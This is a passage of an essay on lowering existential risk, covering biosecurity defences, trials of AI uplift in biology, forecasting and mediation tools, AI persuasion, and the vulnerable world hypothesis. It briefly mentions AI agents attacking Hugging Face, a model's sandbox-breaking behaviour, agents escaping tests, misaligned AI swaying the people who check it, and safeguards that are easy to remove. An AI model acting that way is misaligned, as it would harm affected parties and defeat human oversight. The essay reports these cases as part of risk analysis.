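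Cleaning the air requires less of people. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and 35 per cent of the animals became infected. When ultraviolet lamps treated the air in the ward, under 10 per cent did. In Philadelphia schools in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught measles in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, probably because children also infected each other outside class.

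The most extreme option Shulman considers is to build homes and offices like the highest-security laboratories, where filters and sterilization keep germs from escaping. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot. At $1,000 per square foot, the average Briton's 800 square feet of living space would cost $800,000. Building that much for everyone would take more than 50 years of the world's present output. He expects mass production to cut the price severalfold, and AI and robots to make the world richer by orders of magnitude.

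This is the only layer that needs advanced AI. Governments could already buy respirators, monitor sewage, and install filters and lamps. Advanced AI would make these measures cheaper and could let robots do the work that now takes people outdoors during an outbreak.

### Vaccines and drugs

AI might help most with designing vaccines and drugs, but design is already quick. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public in December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 11 months, so faster design would save little time unless AI also sped up those stages.

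Governments have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days. That would be a major improvement, but a germ that doubled every three days without slowing could spread from one person to eight billion in that time. Detection and barriers would need to slow such a pandemic before vaccines could end it.

### What AI adds to an attack

The same progress could help people who want to start a pandemic. The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and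 OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and its results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

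The finer measurements point to a small benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked and finished one task about six days faster. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). Both groups still named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, including finding materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because its participants had only eight weeks and its models are now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that wrong advice explains part of the poor result. Models from 2026 no longer make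 those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence in any case.

Computer-based tests show a much larger effect. In a study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems. *Novice Uplift?*, a blogger's critique, points out that their accuracy rose from 5 per cent to 17, so they still got most answers wrong. Computer tests are quick, whereas the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and, according to METR (2026), took four people more than a year. By the time such a trial is finished, developers will probably always have replaced the models it tested.

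### What developers report

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The second threshold matters more for existential risk, since a new weapon could be worse than anything in nature.

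In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" (*System Card*, 2026). It also treats its smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which suggests that the ability to help with known weapons is spreading beyond the most powerful models.

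Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did not trigger CB-2 either. The blogger Zvi quotes the company's findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Zvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. In an outside review of the September verdict, MCNAIR noted that the verdict depended heavily on tests that need many people to run, and found no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

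Anthropic's public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, but vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI has also treated its leading models as potentially dangerous in biology since July 2025.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports cases of attempted misuse that the company disclosed in September. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* puts the number at five, all involving researchers outside the United States. The experts in that article think AI does not yet make biological weapons easy to produce for ordinary people, who would still need skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. They worry more about models that anyone can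 download and run privately, because no company can block requests to them. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

### The dangerous interval

Even if defence wins in the end, attackers may be ready first, because they need only one success, while protection has to reach billions of people. Suppose that in an unprotected world the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic rises evenly from zero to 2 per cent over ten years and then stays there. Suppose also that protection takes 20 years to spread evenly from nobody to everybody. The risk in any year is then that year's chance of a pandemic in an unprotected world multiplied by the share of people still unprotected.

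| When protection starts to spread | Highest yearly chance of a pandemic | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years after the threat begins | 2.0% | 26% |
| 5 years after | 1.5% | 18% |
| At the same time | 1.0% | 11% |
| 5 years before | 0.6% | 5% |

Most such pandemics would not be existential catastrophes. If one in ten were, the existential risk would be about 3 per cent in the first row, close to Ord's figure, and about half a per cent in the last. All of that risk would fall within a few decades.

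Richard Moulange, interviewed in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1 to 2 per cent in 2026 alone and expects it to rise significantly. Shulman is more hopeful. He thinks humanity will probably get through some years or decades of vulnerability, because states have rarely used weapons of mass destruction against each other and terrorists find it hard to invent such weapons. If protection spreads fast enough, he says, there may never be a time of perils from biology.

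Delaying attackers by five years moves the world down one row, as does starting protection five years earlier. An expert interviewed in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* says that keeping dangerous knowledge secret can only gain time. In this model, that time helps only if people use it to spread protection. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA should provide some. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medicine as well as prevent misuse. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

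### How low and for how long

In Thorstad's most hopeful case, the total risk from all sources can be at most 0.01 per cent per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would have to fall more than 300-fold for that risk alone to stay within the limit. Several imperfect layers of defence could achieve this. If early warning, respirators, clean air and vaccines each failed one time in five, and failed independently, all four would fail together once in 625 attacks. The risk would then be about 0.005 per cent per century.

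Neglect, however, can disable every layer at once. If all protection lapsed for one year in each century and attacks stayed as likely as before, the lapse alone would leave a risk of about 0.03 per cent per century. To keep the risk below 0.01 per cent, lapses would have to total less than four months per century. The risk would be higher if attackers could wait for a lapse.

Governments have a poor record of maintaining protections against disease. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them. By early 2020 the stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require. California bought mobile hospitals and 50 million masks in 2006, then stopped paying to maintain them in 2011. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 and lost that status in 2025, after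 too many parents had left their children unvaccinated.

Shulman expects societies to invest more in protection as the threat becomes more serious. Investment can also fall, since people who have been safe for decades see little reason to pay for it. Protection lasts better when people also want it for other reasons. Cities have kept their drinking water clean for over a century, and few residents think of epidemics when they pay for it. Filters and lamps that prevented ordinary colds could become just as routine, and hospitals would buy sequencing machines for patient care anyway. Stockpiled respirators have no everyday use. Replacing 40 million of them every ten years would cost about $200 million a year at $50 each, and legislators would have to keep approving the money through long periods when nobody needed them.

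## AI forecasters, mediators and advisers

Societies tend to stop paying for protection once a danger has been out of sight for long enough. Better filters or cheaper masks cannot fix this failure of judgement. Sagan and Ord trace the time of perils to a similar failure, in which humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. If AI could make people wiser about as fast as other technology makes them more powerful, societies might see dangers coming, agree on what to do, and avoid them for good.

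Thorstad reports a version of this argument in which people play little part. In this version, a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone has the foresight to push existential risk down to a permanently low level. The superintelligence would also need the power to act on that foresight, so the argument depends on something like an AI-enforced constitution, which would work whether or not people stayed wise.

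In a more modest version, people make the decisions and AI helps them make better ones. The AI adviser does not need to be superintelligent or control an army, but people have to take its advice.

### From foresight to safety

AI advice can end the time of perils only if forecasts identify the dangers and the policies that would reduce them, enough people believe the forecasts, and governments and companies take effective action in time. Societies then have to keep this up for thousands of years.

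If a correct forecast, general belief in it, a timely decision and an effective remedy each happen nine times in ten, all four happen together about 66 per cent of the time. A risk of 20 per cent per century would then fall to about 7 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but Thorstad's most hopeful case requires a risk of 0.01 per cent, which means each of the four could fail only about once in 8,000 times.

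Societies often get more than one chance to respond to a danger. If a danger gave eight warnings, and people's response to each was independent of the others, they would miss all eight only about once in 5,000 times. The argument is therefore much stronger for slow dangers than for sudden ones, such as an engineered germ or a misaligned superintelligence, which might give one warning or none. Damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, was a slow danger. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, after 13 years of research and the discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

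### What Forethought wants to build

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the most complete plan for such advisers. Some of its tools would help people understand their situation by forecasting, checking facts or working on hard moral questions. Others would help people cooperate by finding bargains and checking that all parties keep them. The rest would address particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research or detecting new pathogens.

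Forethought expects the market to produce many of these tools anyway. But it argues that when AI is improving quickly, a few months' head start could get a protective tool ready before the danger it counters arrives. Speeding up a useful tool also doesn't require the agreement of others, as slowing down a dangerous technology often does. In 2025 Forethought suggested that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up such tools.

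Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools in more detail. One would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the system would turn this into several questions with checkable answers, look for similar past cases, search for recent information, and report probabilities. It would also explain how the new questions might miss what the person wanted to know.

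The other two are a scenario planner and an automatic analyst. A government could describe a policy to the planner, which would simulate the outcome hundreds of times, with AI playing the people involved and an AI umpire deciding what follows from their choices. The analyst would work mainly from public information and write a short report on what the people in any news story stand to gain.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that highlight misleading sentences, trace claims to their origins, track how reliable public figures have been, and warn people who are about to do something they may regret.

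Forethought thinks basic versions are feasible now but expects the scenario planner to be hard to trust. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the umpire would distort every simulation. Forecasting gives much faster feedback, so researchers have been able to test it.

### Contests between people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and these more often concern one-off events.

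The human benchmark for AI forecasters is superforecasters, people who have consistently predicted events better than nearly everyone else. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Each forecaster receives a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In an earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match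 superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. On questions from prediction markets it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time, so the result suggests parity rather than superiority.

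The comparison is also indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises further doubts. Superforecasters do best in teams, but in the 2024 round they worked separately and under severe time pressure. Some models copied market prices when they had access to them, and GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in a table of early results, but by mid-April only one still did.

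Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. The July results have also superseded its figures, which put the best AI's error on market questions about 50 per cent above the superforecasters'. But its points about method still apply. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, likewise concludes that nobody had yet tested claims of parity strictly enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

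Tournaments are a second source of evidence. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times.

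The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written before the win, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compared such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests.

AI can probably match very good human forecasters on events a few weeks or months away. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while AI from the company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price, a small country's health ministry could get a forecast for every outbreak it heard of.

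### Disasters without a track record

No forecaster has a record of predicting existential catastrophes, and success with other events may reveal little, because mistakes about rare events barely affect the Brier score. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, a forecaster who puts it at 1 per cent scores an average of 0.00008 points worse on that question than one who gives the true chance. A forecaster who calls the disaster impossible scores an average of 0.000001 points worse. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.02, about 250 times the larger of these penalties, so a forecaster could rank first despite very poor estimates of catastrophic risk.

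The writer Nassim Taleb has long made a similar objection. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) argues that expert judgement fails to reflect extreme risks, and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for assessing them. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against an earlier attack by Taleb, questions whether anyone can justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how likely the disaster is. People who decide how much to spend on preventing extinction cannot avoid guessing its probability, but tournaments do little to show whose guess is best.

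Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, accepts part of this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. They propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. That might work among people who think independently, but copies of one AI model would predict one another almost perfectly even when they were all wrong.

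Forecasters can still study events that could lead to disasters, such as laboratory leaks, failed treaty inspections, and AI agents that escape from tests. These happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored. But someone has to judge how likely each is to grow into a catastrophe, and there is no record to base that judgment on.

Governments also need to predict what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that ordinary forecasting contests do not test such predictions. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

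A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead about cause and effect. For example, countries that inspect their laboratories may have more accidents than others because the accidents made them start inspecting. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

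AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Its examples include their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year.

Some experts count all these misses as one large error, because different AI abilities advance together, and they expect forecasters to do better later. But forecasters have done worst on AI, the largest danger on Ord's list, where mistakes could do the most harm. The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over decades. Forethought admits that past cases are least helpful for some of the most important questions.

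### The Habermas Machine

Accurate forecasts do little good if people cannot agree on a response. The best-known attempt to use AI to help them agree is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and open discussion.

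Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The members read the winning statement, criticise it, and receive a revised version.

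Tessler and his colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The successful statements followed the majority but also gave weight to dissenters' views. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

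A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's greatest advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups at once. But it does not check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believes that a laboratory is safe, its statement will repeat the mistake. The participants also had little to lose by agreeing, unlike governments negotiating over weapons.

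Forethought's later designs include a facilitator that would quickly find where a group agrees and disagrees, and an automatic negotiator for complicated bargains. Each party would tell a neutral system its confidential aims, and the system would look for a deal they could all accept.

An AI negotiator might find agreements that rival powers would miss because neither would reveal enough to the other. Both would first have to trust it to be neutral and keep their secrets, and they would have the same doubts about AI treaty inspectors. Forethought also warned in 2025 that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion, or could lock humanity into choices before it was wise enough to make them.

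### How AI wins arguments

An AI system that is good at finding words people accept can also change their minds for someone else's benefit. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford researcher who worked on the Habermas Machine, later helped test how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

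In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

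| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

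The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from supplying more information faster, not from some skill at argument that people lack. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Such limits would remove the advantage, but few companies would choose to slow their chatbots down.

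The study measured participants' opinions after one text conversation, and all of them had agreed to take part. In ordinary life, people can ignore a chatbot they distrust. Even so, AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. It could help a government accept an unwelcome warning, but earlier experiments have used chatbots both to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to talk them into believing them. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others (2025) found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

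If rival campaigns used equally good AI, their effects might partly cancel out. But a company or government that controlled the AI adviser most people used would have no equal opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that misaligned AI could influence the people responsible for checking it.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Correct warnings often fail to change decisions. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the maker of its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, close to today's best estimate. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since then. More accurate forecasts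 would probably have made little difference in these cases, because the people who had to act were worried about deadlines, costs or rivals.

Too many warnings could make matters worse. Suppose an AI reviews 100,000 research projects, 100 of which could lead to a catastrophe. It flags 99 of those 100, but also 1 per cent of the safe projects. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,100 alarms are false, and officials may soon stop investigating any of them. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm afterwards if people heed it and prevent the disaster.

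Fast technological change would leave less time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In their example, if the twentieth century had been compressed this way, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

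AI advisers could do the analysis in minutes, but they could not speed up parliaments or elections, or shorten the time people need to change their minds. Governments could keep pace by letting the advisers make more of the decisions, but people would then have less influence over events.

So far, many buyers want forecasts that others do not have. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy, and that a co-founder of the company Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on a prediction market. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

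A private forecast does not create shared belief, and it may help schemers as much as cautious governments. Preseen's other co-founder said he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought wants these tools to reach as many people as possible, partly because those who could afford the best foresight might otherwise outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### One model, one mistake

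If nine independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. Nine advisers who rely on the same AI model do no better than one, so some of the best forecasting systems combine models from different companies. But those companies train their models on much of the same text, and many forecasters can be wrong in the same direction, as they were when they repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

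Countries that make different mistakes can learn from one another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders quickly while other countries waited, and everyone could compare the results. If nearly every government consulted the same two or three models, most would probably make the same choice. Shared mistakes matter especially for existential risk, because humanity usually survives a mistake that only some countries make. A flaw planted in a popular model would also reach all its users at once.

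Independent human forecasters would be a useful check on AI forecasts, but AI is undercutting their prices. FutureSearch's co-founder says the company's superforecaster knows machines will surpass him. Governments could pay people to keep forecasting, as they pay reserve soldiers to keep training. Governments could also publish the kinds of questions each AI system answers badly, so that users know when to consult other sources.

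### Keeping a society wise

A society that has learned to avoid a danger can forget how. In 1795 the British navy began issuing lemon juice on its ships, which nearly eliminated scurvy, a deadly disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. Steamships had made voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed the limes were less effective, and some doctors came to blame tainted meat for the disease. Polar explorers were still dying of scurvy early in the twentieth century.

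AI could make this kind of forgetting much less likely by explaining the reasons for old precautions to each new generation, but it could not stop leaders from ignoring the explanation. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, then stopped funding it in 1995. Leaders could switch off an AI adviser just as easily. Preventing anyone from switching off or overruling the AI would make it a ruler instead of an adviser.

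AI advice could begin to lower risk within a few years, since forecasting tools already exist, but it would work only while people listened to it. Even one reckless century after every hundred safe ones would undo most of the benefit, and lapses are unlikely to be rarer than that if each generation's leaders must choose to listen.

Institutions can sometimes act wisely even when their members are not unusually wise. One reader who replied to Thorstad thought that organising people in new ways, with the right flows of information, could probably produce political systems robust enough to correct their own errors. In that case, the time of perils might end with little or no AI. The reader conceded that such systems are currently far out of reach, and that the social technology they require might itself count as AI. When Thorstad asked for the argument, the reader said that the case based on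 AI was by some way the strongest and that nobody had worked out the alternatives.

Institutions that correct errors well usually have past errors to study. Air-accident investigators have helped make flying very safe because they can examine the wreckage of each crash and use what they learn to improve other aircraft. An institution that protected humanity from extinction would have to learn from near misses, simulations and forecasts instead, and AI might supply the simulations and forecasts.

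## Dangerous inventions that AI brings forward

Some inventions might leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake of making them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies that would devastate almost any civilization that discovered them. AI could add to this danger by speeding up invention of every kind, even if people never lost control of it.

### The urn of inventions

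Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no ball can be put back once drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

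In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. There, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later, people would have begun to destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

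The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

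By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That is well short of an existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still face a low existential risk. He describes four ways such devastation could happen.

| Bostrom's label | Who causes the devastation | His example | What might prevent it |
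|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials | Police who can stop nearly every attempt |
| Type 2a | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack | Whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed | A global authority that can restrain states |
| Type 2b | Huge numbers of people who each do slight damage | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | A global authority that makes every state do its part |
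| Type 0 | Responsible people who misjudge a hidden risk | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution before the first use |

Physicists consider the last example almost impossible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated, correctly, that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

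AI itself could produce a danger of the second type in the table. In a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and letting a more reckless rival launch first.

### Bostrom's remedies

Halting all technological development would remove the danger, but Bostrom thinks this is nearly impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Like McAleese, he prefers to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. This works only where protection is possible. A vulnerability closes when people can afford to prevent the damage or when no one can cause it any longer. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

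Making people less violent would help little against a weapon that anyone could build. Suppose that 1,000 people would use such a weapon, and that the number of attackers needed to wreck civilization is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of would-be attackers to 500 would save civilization only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000, which has about one chance in ten. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the danger by 5 or 10 per cent.

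Bostrom concludes that only two measures would give general protection: policing good enough to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction, and a global authority that can settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. To illustrate the first, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

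The police would have to stop almost every attempt. If one person in a million wanted to end the world, there would be about 8,000 such people. If each made one attempt and the police missed one attempt in 10,000, the chance that somebody succeeded would be 55 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

Governments would also have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because they might get only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that they could keep it on standby, but he concedes that somebody could later switch it on to impose a tyranny. He says little about the difficulties and doesn't judge whether the protection is worth the danger. AI makes the system more practical because it could watch billions of recordings at once, but the same improvements in AI could also bring the black ball closer.

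### A century in a decade

Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do research as well as people, its contribution will grow much faster. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year, so effective training compute was growing more than tenfold. The cost of running a model of given ability was also falling roughly tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers that developers could run would therefore grow about 25-fold a year.

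If AI's research effort equalled humanity's in one year, it would be about 25 times as large the next. Progress would not speed up by as much, because experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect it to speed up enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Their argument depends on the trends lasting until AI equals human researchers. They thought the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into power shortages and other limits, which would take about six years at the earlier rate of growth.

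They expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. This unevenness could favour harmful inventions. AI might help someone design a new germ on a computer in days, while testing a vaccine on people would still take months.

Human decisions would not speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a Cuban missile crisis that lasts only 31 hours. They also compare the accelerated decade to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. They argue that fast progress brings problems for which people should prepare, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

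### Why an obedient superintelligence could still be dangerous

The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to the idea that alignment would make superintelligence safe. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. Relativity and quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computers, but also to nuclear weapons. He thinks this is almost inevitable, because anyone who understands what the world is made of can change it in many ways. A superintelligence that was only a tool would give its users far more of this understanding.

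Nielsen asks whether there is an easy recipe for ending humanity that people have not been clever enough to find but a superintelligence could. Safeguards could make a system refuse to reveal it, but he thinks they are easy to remove. He compares a safe AI to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if the cook gets any one of them slightly wrong.

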